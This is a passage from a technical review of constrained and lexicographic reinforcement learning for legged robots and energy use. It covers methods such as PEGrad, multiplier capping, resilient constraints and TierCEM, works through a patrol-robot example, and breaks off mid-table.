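Π₁ = policies in Π₀ whose J₁ is within ε₁ of the best in Π₀

Π₂ = policies in Π₁ whose J₂ is within ε₂ of the best in Π₁

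and so on. Here J₁ is the return on the most important objective, J₂ is the return on the next (for energy, minus the expected consumption), and each ε is a tolerance.

Allowing a tolerance means the designer must again choose a trade-off. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres per second, the patrol robot drives at 1.9 metres per second and draws 164 watts, so giving up 5% of its speed saves 9% of its power. Unlike a fixed task floor, the tolerance is relative to the best return the agent can reach, which the designer may not know. If worn wheels cut the robot's top speed to 1.8, it cannot meet a floor of 1.9, but a tolerance of 0.1 lets it drive at 1.7.

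When the agent has a short list of actions, Skalse and colleagues filter the list at every decision. Suppose three routes have estimated task values of 10, 9.9 and 7 and would use 50, 30 and 10 joules. With a tolerance of 0.2, the agent drops the third route and takes the second, which uses less energy than the first. Skalse and colleagues proved that this method finds a lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, the tolerance is smaller than any difference between two actions' values, which is generally unknown in advance. With a larger tolerance τ, small losses on the main task can add up to τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A tolerance of 0.1 with γ at 0.99 allows a loss of 10, out of a largest possible return of 100 if no reward exceeds 1.

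A robot can't list every possible motor command, so Skalse and colleagues also give a version of their method for policy networks. It improves the policy on the first objective, records the return, and uses Lagrange multipliers to keep it near that level while improving the next objective. In their safety tests, the first objective was to reduce the safety cost and the second was to increase the reward. In a grid with unsafe squares, one of their agents was the safest of all those tested but earned no reward. Similarly, a patrol robot that put saving energy ahead of patrolling would stand still.

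### Projecting the energy gradient

PEGrad, short for projecting energy gradients, is the method of Peri and colleagues. It applies strict priority to each small change in the policy during training. Two separate networks estimate future task reward and future energy use. From these estimates, the algorithm calculates two gradients, g for raising the task return J and e for lowering energy use. For a small change d in the policy's parameters θ,

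J(θ + d) ≈ J(θ) + g·d

where g·d is the sum of the products of matching entries. If d is perpendicular to g, then g·d is zero and the task return stays the same to first order, much as a walker who goes straight across a slope neither climbs nor descends. PEGrad therefore removes the part of e that lies along g:

e⊥ = e − (g·e / g·g) g

Taking the product of g with both sides gives g·e⊥ = g·e − g·e = 0, so the remainder is perpendicular to g.

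The remainder can still be much longer than g, and the approximation holds only for small changes. PEGrad shortens it when necessary, so that the energy part of the update is never longer than the task part:

update = g + s·e⊥, where s = min(1, |g| / |e⊥|)

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, with g = (3, 4) and e = (5, −10). Then g·e is −25 and g·g is 25, so e⊥ = e + g = (8, −6). Since e⊥ has length 10 and g has length 5, s is one half and the energy part becomes (4, −3). The table compares the resulting update with two alternatives. The gains are first-order rates for a very small step.

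| Update | Direction | Gain in task return | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient only | (3, 4) | 25 | −25 |
| Both gradients added | (8, −6) | 0 | 100 |
| PEGrad | (7, 1) | 25 | 25 |

Simply adding the task and energy gradients saves the most energy but stops all progress on the task. With PEGrad, the task return rises as fast as it does when training ignores energy, and energy use falls instead of rising.

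The guarantee is only local. Suppose the task return is −(x² + y²) and the parameters are at (1, 0), where the gradient points along x. A step of 0.1 in the y direction is perpendicular to the gradient but still lowers the return by 0.01, and a step of 0.2 lowers it by 0.04. The task part of later updates can recover such losses. The algorithm also estimates g from a limited batch of experience, so the energy step is perpendicular to an estimate rather than to the true gradient. Small steps may also never reach a gait that uses less energy if every path to it passes through worse ones.

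### PEGrad in simulation and on a robot

Peri and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with three training runs each. The tasks were walking and running for a four-legged robot; standing, walking, trotting and running for a dog; and standing, sitting, walking and running for a humanoid. Task returns stayed about as high as without an energy term, and they report 64% less torque, which they call an average in one place and a maximum in another. For the humanoid, the comparison policy already had the benchmark's energy penalties.

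They also tried fixed torque weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. On four of the six tasks with four-legged bodies, PEGrad's combination of return and torque lay beyond the trade-offs found with the fixed weights. PEGrad also needed less training than the standard method to make the humanoid walk and run. A fixed weight of 0.1 had the same benefit, so it came from penalising effort and not from the projection.

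The details of the update mattered a great deal. An older technique, PCGrad, removes the shared part of two gradients only when they conflict (g·e is negative). Peri and colleagues adapted it to put the task first, but without PEGrad's limit on the length of the energy part. The adapted version lost much of the return on the more energetic tasks, and the humanoid fell over, barely using its motors. They suspect the missing limit was the cause, but they didn't test it separately.

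A test on a real Unitree Go2 compared PEGrad with the policy that used a hand-tuned torque weight of 0.0002. The reported currents are a few milliamps, far too small for a walking robot, so the table gives only relative differences.

| Test | Current, relative to tuned penalty | Torque, relative to tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 6% more | 3% less |
| Walking on rubber | 20% less | 16% less |
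| Walking on concrete | 25% less | 23% less |
| Walking on grass | 8% less | 12% less |

When the robot stood, the difference in current was smaller than the variation in the tuned policy's own readings, so PEGrad brought no gain there. The gains in walking are substantial, but the projection may not account for all of them. Peri and colleagues chose the tuned policy's penalty weight of 0.0002 because of the task reward it achieved, and a higher weight might have saved more energy. They also list the tuned penalty as squared torque, whereas PEGrad lowered the sum of absolute torques. Outdoors, the robot sometimes walked more slowly than commanded, which by itself would reduce the current.

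PEGrad adds little computing time. On one graphics card, training took about four and a half hours with or without it. On a shared cluster, training took 8.4 hours with PEGrad and 7.6 hours without it.

### A second policy as the standard

Before PEGrad, Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, pursued the same aim with two policies. One learns from the task reward alone. The other, the thrifty policy, maximises

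α × task return − energy use

and training adjusts α like the multiplier for a task floor. The floor here is the task-only policy's current return, so it moves up as that policy improves. Both policies need their own simulated experience, so each round of training takes more simulation than with a single policy.

Mahankali and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree Go1, using an energy formula fitted to the robot's battery consumption. They compared the resulting policy with policies trained using nine fixed energy weights, from 0 to 0.02. On flat ground, the robot had to move at least as fast as a commanded speed of up to 1 metre per second. The method's policy followed commands better than any of the fixed-weight policies, but at low speeds it used more energy than the policy with the best-tuned weight. On bumps of up to 15 centimetres, it followed commands better than the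 policy with the best-tuned weight above 0.4 metres per second and also used less energy.

In a third task, the reward rose with forward speed, with no cap. The thrifty policy reached a peak of 2.86 metres per second in simulation, compared with 2.12 for a policy trained with no energy term and between 1.37 and 1.64 for those with fixed energy weights. This is surprising because strict priority should have little energy to save in such a task, and the thrifty policy should at best match one trained on speed alone. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that adjusting the weight during training made the difference. Whatever the cause, training on speed alone had missed much faster ways of running. A task-only policy can therefore fall well short of the best possible return, which makes it a weaker standard for judging the thrifty one.

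On the real Go1, the energy-saving policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the run ended. The comparison policy, trained with a fixed weight of 0.01, peaked at about 1.5. The researchers did not run the faster policy trained without an energy penalty, because its behaviour in simulation looked unsafe.

The method still needs a starting value for the energy weight, which was 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 on rough ground and in the speed task. Mahankali and colleagues don't report how much these values affect the results.

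A simpler approach gives the task priority only at the start of training. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, train on the task reward until it stops improving, then add terms for effort and smoothness. They recalculate the rewards of earlier experience with the new terms, so the agent can keep learning from it. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, with a quarter of the weight on the extra terms, this raised the success rate from 62.1% to 97.6%, but success fell when the extra terms had more weight. The final weight still sets the trade-off, as it does with any penalty that rises during training.

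### How much a task leaves to save

Suppose the patrol robot can also weave from side to side at a speed u, which adds 10u² watts without moving it along the corridor. Its power is then 20 + 40v² + 10u². With forward speed v as the reward, the task gradient is (1, 0), and the direction that lowers power fastest is (−80v, −20u). Projection removes the first entry and keeps the second, so the robot stops weaving but speeds up to 2 metres per second. If it had been weaving at 1 metre per second, stopping saves 10 watts out of 190. Most of the power goes into forward speed, which strict priority does not reduce.

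An agent can save far more energy when its reward is capped. Six of the ten tasks that Peri and colleagues used come from a benchmark that limits the reward to 1 per step, so an agent at the cap gains nothing from extra effort. This probably helps explain the large savings in simulation.

However, PEGrad's rescaling rule can prevent energy savings when the task reward is capped. If the patrol robot's reward stops rising at 1 metre per second and the robot is driving at 1.5, the task gradient is zero. The rule then shortens the energy step to zero as well, although slowing to 1 metre per second would not reduce the reward. In real training, the estimated gradient is rarely exactly zero because of noise, so the policy can keep changing, but the energy steps may be very small just where the robot could save energy without hurting the task.

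Strict priority also protects only what the task reward measures. In early experiments, the Go2 used odd gaits that kept up the commanded speed, so the ranking did not rule them out.

### More than two ranks

An owner might want to rank the task first, then wear, then energy. Peri and colleagues suggest applying PEGrad repeatedly down such a list, with a separate network to estimate each objective, but leave this for future work. On the Go2, they ranked only energy below the other objectives. The terms for tracking speed, moving naturally and staying level still shared one reward with hand-set weights.

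In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) divide many reward terms into two ranks: task terms first, then terms that encourage efficient or steady movement. When a lower-ranked gradient conflicts with a task gradient, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of the lower-ranked one. When gradients of the same rank conflict, it adjusts them equally.

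This method earned more total reward than ordinary PPO on 10 of 13 standard simulated tasks, and averaged 4.6% more across all 13. A version that treated every term equally averaged 4.8% more, so the ranking didn't help on those tasks. It did help on two harder tasks with extra objectives. In humanoid running, the gain was 80% with the ranking and 31% without it. In throwing, the ranked version gained 3% and the unranked one lost 65%. These scores measure total reward, not how much energy the robots used. Training took up to 54% longer, depending on the task.

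This method keeps the relative sizes of the reward terms, including their hand-set weights, unlike the adapted PCGrad that failed for Peri and colleagues. The method's success is consistent with their suspicion that an oversized energy gradient caused that failure. Because the method keeps the weights, designers still have to choose them.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles a full ranking of objectives. Each update follows the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective as closely as it can without making any higher-ranked objective worse, to first order. If the objectives conflict so strongly that no such update exists, learning stops. The method therefore keeps a random number of the top objectives at each update and ignores the rest, dropping more from the bottom if the update would still be zero. Without this step, an agent with two ranked goals ended up doing better on the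 less important one.

With the step, the agent avoided an obstacle, stayed on the map and went to whichever goal ranked higher. Two earlier lexicographic methods, including the policy-network version by Skalse and colleagues, failed to complete all the subtasks. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to settings that are hard to choose. In all of these tests, a point moved around a flat map with three or four ranked objectives, none of which was energy or wear.

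## What happens when the requirements cannot all be met?

Suppose the patrol robot's owner demands at least 1 metre per second on at most 60 watts. With the original power formula, exactly one speed satisfies both demands. Any extra load makes them incompatible. The robot must then slow down, exceed its power limit or do both. Which of these happens, and how suddenly, depends largely on how the designer specified the requirements.

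### Measuring graceful degradation

A robot degrades gracefully if its task performance and its compliance with limits decline gradually as conditions worsen. To test this, researchers can vary a number q that measures how far conditions have worsened, such as the extra weight on the robot's back. They can then plot the task return J(π, q) of a policy π against q, with a separate curve for the violation of each limit. Both kinds of curve are needed because a robot can keep its speed by draining the battery, or stay within its limits by barely moving.

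*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) expresses "gradually" as a formula, with q as the probability that a disturbance strikes:

|J(π, q₁) − J(π, q₂)| ≤ L·|q₁ − q₂|

If L is 5, raising q by 0.1 can lower the return by at most 0.5. The paper assumes this bound for its theory of training that gets gradually harder, but does not prove that it holds for real robots.

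*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations. In a soft total, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, while a hard total counts only the excesses. If the patrol robot alternates between drawing 20 watts on one mission and 100 on the next, then after every two missions its soft violation of a 60-watt limit is zero, but its hard violation has grown by 40 watts. Neither total shows the largest single excess, which is the one that would blow a fuse.

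The range of q also matters. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) tested language-model agents under increasingly strong disturbances. At extreme enough levels, every training method could collapse, and the differences between methods meant little.

It also matters whether the robot retrains after the change. Under the original conditions, a penalty weight of 0.0125, a limit of 60 watts and a floor of 1 metre per second all produce a policy of driving at 1 metre per second. If the load then doubles the power needed for movement and the robot holds its speed, it draws 100 watts whichever of the three the designer used. A limit applied only during training has no further effect once the policy is in use.

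If the policy cannot sense the change, something else has to correct its behaviour. This could be an operator who chooses another point on a Pareto front, or a multiplier that keeps updating, as in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. A separate controller can also limit the policy's motions. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) used one on a legged robot and changed the limits without retraining the policy. The hip joint hit its mechanical stop when its range was not limited, but too narrow a range kept the robot from reaching its target speed of 1 metre per second.

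Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, tested a fixed policy more systematically. Their simulated four-legged robot had to position the end of its arm accurately in lunar gravity. They varied the terrain over five levels of difficulty and, unlike in training, made the ground yield underfoot. The average position error was 3.2 centimetres under nominal conditions and stayed about the same over the range of difficulty they consider realistic for a mission.

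### The patrol robot in worse conditions

Suppose the patrol robot does retrain after each change. A heavier load raises its power to 20 + 80v² watts, while extra electronics raise it to 70 + 40v² watts. The table gives the best speed and the resulting power in each case.

| Specification | Original | Heavier load | Extra electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight of 0.0125 | 1 m/s, 60 W | 0.5 m/s, 40 W | 1 m/s, 110 W |
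| Limit of 60 W | 1 m/s, 60 W | 0.71 m/s, 60 W | 0 m/s, 70 W |
| Floor of 1 m/s | 1 m/s, 60 W | 1 m/s, 100 W | 1 m/s, 110 W |

The fixed penalty makes the robot too cautious under the heavier load and lets it draw nearly twice the limit with the extra electronics.

With the extra electronics, the robot draws 70 watts even when standing still, so it cannot meet the 60-watt limit. Training with a multiplier still pushes the power as low as possible, so the robot stops moving. It then meets neither requirement, because it covers no ground and still draws 10 watts too many. A 300-watt-hour battery would last 4.3 hours with the robot standing still. The robot trained with the old penalty would drain the same battery in 2.7 hours but cover 9.8 kilometres.

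The collapse begins before the limit becomes impossible to meet. If the idle power rises gradually to i watts, the fastest speed within the limit is √((60 − i)/40), which falls to zero as i approaches 60.

| Idle power | Best speed within 60 W | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 1 m/s | 0.0125 |
| 40 W | 0.71 m/s | 0.018 |
| 50 W | 0.5 m/s | 0.025 |
| 59 W | 0.16 m/s | 0.079 |
| 60 W | 0 m/s | none large enough |

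The first extra watt slows the robot by about 1 centimetre per second, and the last slows it by 16. The slope of this curve has no upper bound, so the robot does not degrade gracefully, although it stays within the limit until it stops. The multiplier equals this slope, so a steep rise in the multiplier is a warning that the limit is close to infeasible.

### Runaway multipliers

Paternain and colleagues note that when no policy can meet a constraint, the best multiplier is infinite, and in training the multiplier keeps growing. With the extra electronics, even a stationary patrol robot exceeds the limit by 10 watts, so with a step size of 0.0001 its multiplier rises by at least 0.001 every round. After 1,000 rounds, the multiplier is just over 1 and the robot moves at about a centimetre per second.

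Even if somebody removes the extra electronics after those 1,000 rounds, the multiplier falls by only 0.004 per round, so the robot needs about 250 rounds to get back to half its old speed. Control engineers call this problem integral windup. It would affect a robot that updates its multiplier during use as well as one in training. With several constraints, a multiplier that keeps growing can also outweigh the others, so an impossible power limit may lead the robot to break a joint limit that it could easily meet.

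But a growing multiplier doesn't prove that a limit is impossible to meet. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of infeasibility, imperfect training and badly designed constraints. In their example, a simulated vehicle has to brake before an obstacle. After 50 training steps, the policy let the vehicle enter states where it could no longer satisfy the constraint. After 10,000 steps with the same constraint, the policy kept the vehicle out of those states.

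One example of bad design is a controller that plans only a few steps ahead and must avoid an obstacle within those steps. By the time the obstacle comes within its planning range, the vehicle is going too fast to stop. A longer planning range solves the problem.

Huang and colleagues tried adding limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and step height when training a humanoid to walk. They suggest that many constraints at once may make a policy harder to find, and that handling more of them needs further study. Training could therefore miss a suitable gait that exists, making the limits look infeasible.

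One run without a violation proves that a condition is feasible, but only if the simulator always responds the same way to the same actions. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to build up an estimate of the feasible conditions during training. A failed run doesn't prove that a condition is infeasible, since a better policy might have succeeded.

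### Capping the multiplier

The simplest protection is to cap the multiplier. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) resets the multiplier to the cap whenever an update would take it higher. It proves that if the multiplier is below the cap after the last update, the policy meets the constraint to within a small error that depends on how precisely training has converged. This guarantee does not apply when the multiplier is stuck at the cap, as in the overloaded phone network of Ko and colleagues.

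With a cap of 0.025, the patrol robot slows down as before until its idle power reaches 50 watts. Above that, it keeps driving at 0.5 metres per second, and each further watt of idle power adds a watt to the violation. With the extra electronics, it draws 80 watts. Neither speed nor power now changes abruptly, so this is graceful degradation in the measurable sense. But the robot also exceeds some limits that it could still meet. At an idle power of 59 watts, it could comply by driving at 0.16 metres per second, but it drives at 0.5 and draws 69 watts.

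When the robot cannot meet the limit, the cap in effect acts as a fixed penalty weight. The designer has to decide how much speed the robot should give up to reduce the violation by one watt, but that decision affects its behaviour only in those conditions.

Constraints as terminations, the method of Chane-Sane and colleagues, has a similar safeguard for constraints that can remove only part of the reward. If a limit the robot cannot meet removes at most 25% of the reward, the robot can still get reward for doing its task.

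Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used this method on their lunar robot and found that it weakens penalties in the reward. A violation that removes 25% of the reward also shrinks a penalty of 2 to 1.5, so the robot is penalized less when it breaks a limit. They therefore replaced each penalty with a positive reward for low power, smooth commands or stability.

### Limits that can stretch for a price

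Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let training choose the limits along with the policy. The designer supplies a provisional limit d and a price h(s) for relaxing it by an amount s. For a cost such as power, the problem becomes

maximise J(π) − h(s), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + s

The multiplier λ is the return gained by loosening the limit by one more unit. As the limit loosens, λ falls and the penalty for each further unit, h′(s), rises. Training should therefore loosen the limit until h′(s) = λ, a point that Ding and colleagues call a resilient equilibrium.

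Suppose the penalty for the patrol robot is 0.001s², where s is the number of watts above 60. With the extra electronics, the robot drives at about 0.39 metres per second and draws 76 watts. At this excess of 16 watts, the penalty rises by 0.002 × 16, or 0.032, per watt, and the speed rises at the same rate. The next table compares this penalty with one ten times higher.

| Price | Original | Heavier load | Extra electronics |
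|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001s² | 1.07 m/s, 66 W | 0.74 m/s, 64 W | 0.39 m/s, 76 W |
| 0.01s² | 1.01 m/s, 61 W | 0.71 m/s, 60 W | 0.06 m/s, 70 W |

With the lower penalty, the robot exceeds its power limit even under the original conditions, when it could easily comply. Because the penalty grows with the square of the excess, the first watt over the limit adds almost nothing to it, so the robot always goes over by some amount. The higher penalty nearly removes this excess, but it also brings the robot almost to a halt when the limit cannot be met. A designer who replaces a strict limit with a penalty must again tune a number, though the results change much less abruptly than under a strict limit.

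Ding and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, and that it is unique if the penalty for relaxing the limits rises at an increasing rate (h is strictly convex). The duality gap is zero and the multiplier stays bounded as long as a policy can satisfy some relaxed version of the limits with a margin. This condition is much weaker than usual because any limit can be met once it is loose enough.

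Ding and colleagues give two algorithms. The first one's loss of reward and violation of the relaxed limits, averaged over T rounds of training, both shrink in proportion to 1/√T, but its policy may keep oscillating. Under stronger assumptions, the second algorithm's final policy comes within ε of the best policy after about 1/ε² rounds. The theory covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and they leave algorithms that learn from sampled experience to future work.

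The experiments are small and deliberately start from impossible limits. In a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, the limit required a total of 8 from a quantity that no policy could raise above 5.56. Both algorithms loosened the limit, and they loosened it less when the penalty for doing so was higher. At the lowest penalty, the first algorithm oscillated while the second settled close to the best solution.

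Another experiment used the monitoring problem with a base and two regions, in which the agent should spend as much time as possible at the base. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted time adds up to 10 steps. The agent earned 1 per step in one region, where it needed a total of 7, and 1.2 per step in the other, where it needed 9. It could not meet both requirements because they would take 70% and 75% of its time. The algorithms relaxed one requirement more than the other, depending on how difficult each was to meet.

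On a larger version, a grid of 100 squares, the second algorithm without relaxation produced a policy that never monitored the base area. With relaxation, the policy divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward. Like the patrol robot at a standstill, the policy without relaxation gave up the main objective for limits it could not meet anyway.

Some methods adjust a limit during training to help the agent learn a better policy. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) starts with a loose cost limit so that the policy doesn't settle early on an overcautious solution. Training alternates between raising the reward within the current limit and lowering the cost without losing reward, then moves the limit to the value the designer wanted. The algorithm finishes only when the limit reaches that value, so it cannot help when no policy can meet it.

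### Ranking what gives way

A designer can also decide in advance which requirement the robot should break. For the patrol robot, the ranking might be a minimum speed of 0.5 metres per second, then the 60-watt limit, then as much extra speed as possible. Under the heavier load, the robot drives at 0.71 metres per second. With the extra electronics, it drives at 0.5 metres per second and draws 80 watts. A multiplier cap of 0.025 gives the same results, but a minimum speed is easier for an owner to understand.

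*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to planning, where a program searches for good actions while the robot operates instead of training a policy. Its planner, TierCEM, generates 1,200 random action sequences. It discards those that break the top-ranked constraint, then those that break the next, and so on. If a constraint would eliminate every remaining sequence, the planner keeps the ones that break it least and ignores all lower-ranked constraints for that round. After this filtering, it generates new sequences similar to the best 24 and repeats the process.

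Researchers tested TierCEM on a simulated point that could reach its goal only by leaving its lane or crossing a forbidden region. With a method that put both constraints ahead of the task, the point stood still and reached the goal in none of 20 runs. With TierCEM, which ranked progress first, the point reached the goal in all 20 runs and broke only the lower-ranked constraint each time. When the researchers swapped the ranking of the two constraints, the point broke the other one.

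Penalties could match TierCEM, but only with the right weights. They did so in both orders when one constraint's weight was 25 times the other's. When both constraints had a weight of 2, the point reached the goal in every run but always entered the forbidden region. At a shared weight of 5, it usually stalled and reached the goal in only 2 of 20 runs.

In a harder task, a simulated arm pushed a block towards a goal through a similar lane. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues moved the goal further away and recorded the final error and each violation, the kind of measurement needed to assess graceful degradation. The table gives the error in pixels, then the share of time spent in the forbidden region and outside the lane.

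| Goal | Constraints before task | Task, then region, then lane |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 px / 0.4% / 0.3% | 21 px / 0.5% / 65% |
| Further | 56 px / 1.5% / 1.6% | 16 px / 3.8% / 72% |
| Furthest | 88 px / 3.5% / 3.3% | 31 px / 3.1% / 57% |

As the goal moved away, the method that put constraints first steadily lost accuracy but kept its violations low. TierCEM stayed fairly accurate by leaving the lane. But at the original goal, it was outside the lane 65% of the time and no more accurate than the constraints-first method, which stayed inside. Ranking requirements can therefore lead a robot to break one it could have met, perhaps because the planner must make progress in every round and plans only a short way ahead.

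TierCEM was also sensitive to its settings. When its random sequences varied slightly less, it reached the point task's goal in only 2 of 5 runs with one ranking and in none with the other. Narrowing the lane cut its successes from 10 out of 10 to 2 when avoiding the forbidden region ranked above staying in the lane.

Reinforcement learning can also follow a ranking of limits. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains on recorded data in phases, first reducing violations of the most important limit, then of the next, and only then raising the reward. In a test with limits on crashes and speed, it satisfied whichever limit ranked higher before working on the other. The rule TierCEM uses would have a drawback for a robot that ranks wear last. If the power limit could not be met, the planner would ignore wear altogether, even if two motions that used the same power differed greatly in the damage they did.

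### States in which it is already too late

A limit may be feasible in general but impossible to meet from the robot's current state. Suppose the patrol robot is 300 metres from its charger with 20,000 joules left. At its most efficient speed it uses 57 joules per metre, so it needs about 17,000 joules and can get back. With the heavier load it uses at least 80 joules per metre, or 24,000 joules for the trip, so no policy can get it to the charger, even though the battery isn't empty and the robot hasn't yet broken any rule.

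Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define such states precisely. Let h(s) be positive when a state s breaks the constraint. The best achievable worst case from s is

V*(s) = minimum over policies of the largest h along the path from s

and s is feasible if V*(s) is at most zero. From feasible states, their agent maximises its return without ever breaking the constraint. From the others, it ignores the return and makes the worst violation as small as possible. The loaded robot would therefore slow down to 0.5 metres per second and stop 50 metres from the charger. If it carried on at 1 metre per second, it would stop 100 metres away.

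Yu and colleagues implement this with a separate multiplier for every state. In an infeasible state, the multiplier grows until the violation outweighs the reward, as intended, and a large cap keeps it finite. Because each multiplier applies to only one state, its growth need not worsen the robot's behaviour elsewhere. They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to follow a circle extending beyond its permitted range of heights. The drone stayed within the range and followed the circle closely where it could. Agents with an ordinary penalty or a single multiplier earned more reward but left the permitted range. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the same division into feasible and infeasible states to learn from recorded data.

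Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, put the task and the constraint into separate networks. A task policy proposes an action a, and a second network, called a filter, replaces it with an action b that minimises

|b − a|² + λ·max(0, Q(b) + δ)

Here Q(b) is the predicted worst violation after taking action b, and δ is a safety margin. If a safe action exists, the filter picks one close to the proposal. If none exists, a large λ makes the filter pick nearly the least harmful action.

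The size of λ mattered a great deal in a simple test where an object on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre while its reward pulled it outwards. With λ at the chosen maximum, the object stayed inside in every run that started from a feasible state. With half that maximum it stayed inside in 99.99% of runs, and with a quarter in only 0.01%. From infeasible starting states, the average worst overshoot was 0.15 at the chosen maximum, the same as for the theoretically best controller, and 0.33 at a quarter of it. An ordinary penalty with a weight of 100 also achieved the lowest overshoot from those states.

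Zhang and colleagues then trained a simulated humanoid to keep clear of a region that represented a person. When it only had to walk, it stayed clear in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. When something pushed it hard at the start, it learned to give up its balance and fall away from the person. It stayed clear in 85.5% of those runs, compared with 21.5% without the filter, but its return fell from 123 to 80. With a conventional filter that corrected only the walking command, it stayed clear in 84.5% of runs and had a return of 116, so the last percentage point lowered the return by 36.

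Falling can also damage the robot. The reward penalised contact forces, most heavily on the head and hands, so the humanoid learned to land on sturdier parts. A real Unitree G1 recovered its balance after a light push and fell away from a row of boxes after a strong one. Zhang and colleagues present these as demonstrations and don't report success rates.

An older solution is a fallback policy, a separate controller that takes over in dangerous states. Yu and colleagues describe earlier methods that first learn to recognise such states and then switch between a task policy and a backup. Training has to account for the switching because the backup's actions affect the task policy's results. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains with such interventions and measures reward and the number of falls during training, including on a Unitree Go1 robot.

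The fallback also has to be able to meet the limit, which for the patrol robot is 60 watts. Standing still works with the original electronics, because the robot then draws only 20 watts, but with the extra electronics it draws 70 even when still. To get under the limit, it would have to switch some of the equipment off, which it can do only if the designer has included that among its actions.

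## Which formulation has done best in direct comparisons?

Constraints have outperformed fixed penalties in most published comparisons. Agents trained with constraints stayed closer to a stated limit and often used less power for the same work. But the margin shrinks when the penalty is well designed, and in one 2026 test a penalty outperformed two constrained methods. Researchers have also tested strict priority mostly against fixed penalties, as in the tests of PEGrad, so there is little evidence comparing it with constraints.

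### A minimum speed for the Minitaur

In 2019, Bohez and colleagues tested a constraint against fixed penalties on a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors in each leg. The robot had to walk at a target speed using as little power as possible. Each episode took place on new rough terrain, with random changes to friction, body mass, battery voltage and sensor readings.

The constrained agent had to meet a minimum speed. The other agents earned reward for speed up to the target, minus a fixed weight times the power. The penalty also included a fixed amount whenever a leg hit the body. The table shows how far the average speed was above or below the target, in metres per second, and the power in watts, both averaged over four training runs.

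| Target | Weight 0.003 | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.0003 | Weight 0.0001 | Speed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | −0.10 / 36 | −0.01 / 104 | +0.07 / 112 | +0.10 / 245 | +0.01 / 127 |
| 0.2 m/s | −0.20 / 46 | −0.01 / 210 | +0.15 / 207 | +0.23 / 400 | +0.03 / 107 |
| 0.3 m/s | −0.30 / 50 | +0.06 / 155 | +0.16 / 213 | +0.24 / 430 | +0.04 / 90 |
| 0.4 m/s | −0.40 / 54 | +0.06 / 196 | +0.11 / 306 | +0.32 / 628 | +0.05 / 133 |
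| 0.5 m/s | −0.50 / 61 | +0.13 / 251 | +0.13 / 333 | +0.26 / 808 | +0.05 / 143 |

At a target of 0.5 metres per second, the agent with the floor overshot by 0.05 and used 143 watts. The agents with the best fixed weights overshot by 0.13 and used 251 watts or more. With the largest weight, the robot stood still whatever the target. The result was less clear at 0.1 metres per second, where the agent with a weight of 0.001 used 104 watts, compared with 127 for the agent with the floor, but fell 0.01 short of the target.

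The 127 watts drawn by the agent with a speed floor of 0.1 is a sign of imperfect training. The agent with a floor of 0.3 drew only 90 watts and was fast enough to meet the 0.1 floor too, so training for the lower floor failed to find a policy that used less power.

Imperfect training also explains part of the poor results with penalties. At a target of 0.5 and a weight of 0.003, the robot that stood still earned nothing for speed and drew 61 watts, so it scored about −0.18 per step. The policy trained with the floor drew 143 watts and would have scored up to 0.5 − 0.003 × 143, or 0.07, under the same penalty, so standing still was not the best response to that weight. The agent probably got stuck there before it had learned to walk. The agent with the floor started with nearly all the weight on speed and turned to saving power once it could walk. Raising the penalty gradually during training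 might have helped the other agents in the same way, but the comparison didn't include this.

Without a cap on the reward for speed, none of the weights tested produced a slow walk. The robot travelled to the end of the course at about 1.25 metres per second with the three smaller weights, and again stood still with the largest.

In a second experiment, one policy had to handle every target speed from 0 to 0.5 metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second, the constrained version again overshot by 0.05 but used 361 watts, two and a half times as much as the policy trained for that speed alone. With a fixed weight of 0.001, the robot fell 0.1 metres per second short of the target and used 366 watts, while with a weight of 0.0003 it reached the target and used 594 watts.

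At a target speed of 0.6 metres per second, which was outside the training range, the constrained policy fell 0.04 short and used 774 watts. The policy with a fixed weight of 0.0003 did about as well, falling 0.07 short and using 771 watts. Bohez and colleagues explain that the policies went faster by taking longer strides, and that the legs began to collide beyond the trained range.

### A joint-speed limit for ANYmal

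Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) compared constrained algorithms with each other in *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*. A simulated ANYmal C had to follow speed commands on flat ground without turning any joint faster than 6 radians per second. They aimed for no violations and tried up to five settings per algorithm. The table shows the best result for each algorithm.

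| Algorithm | Settings tried | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
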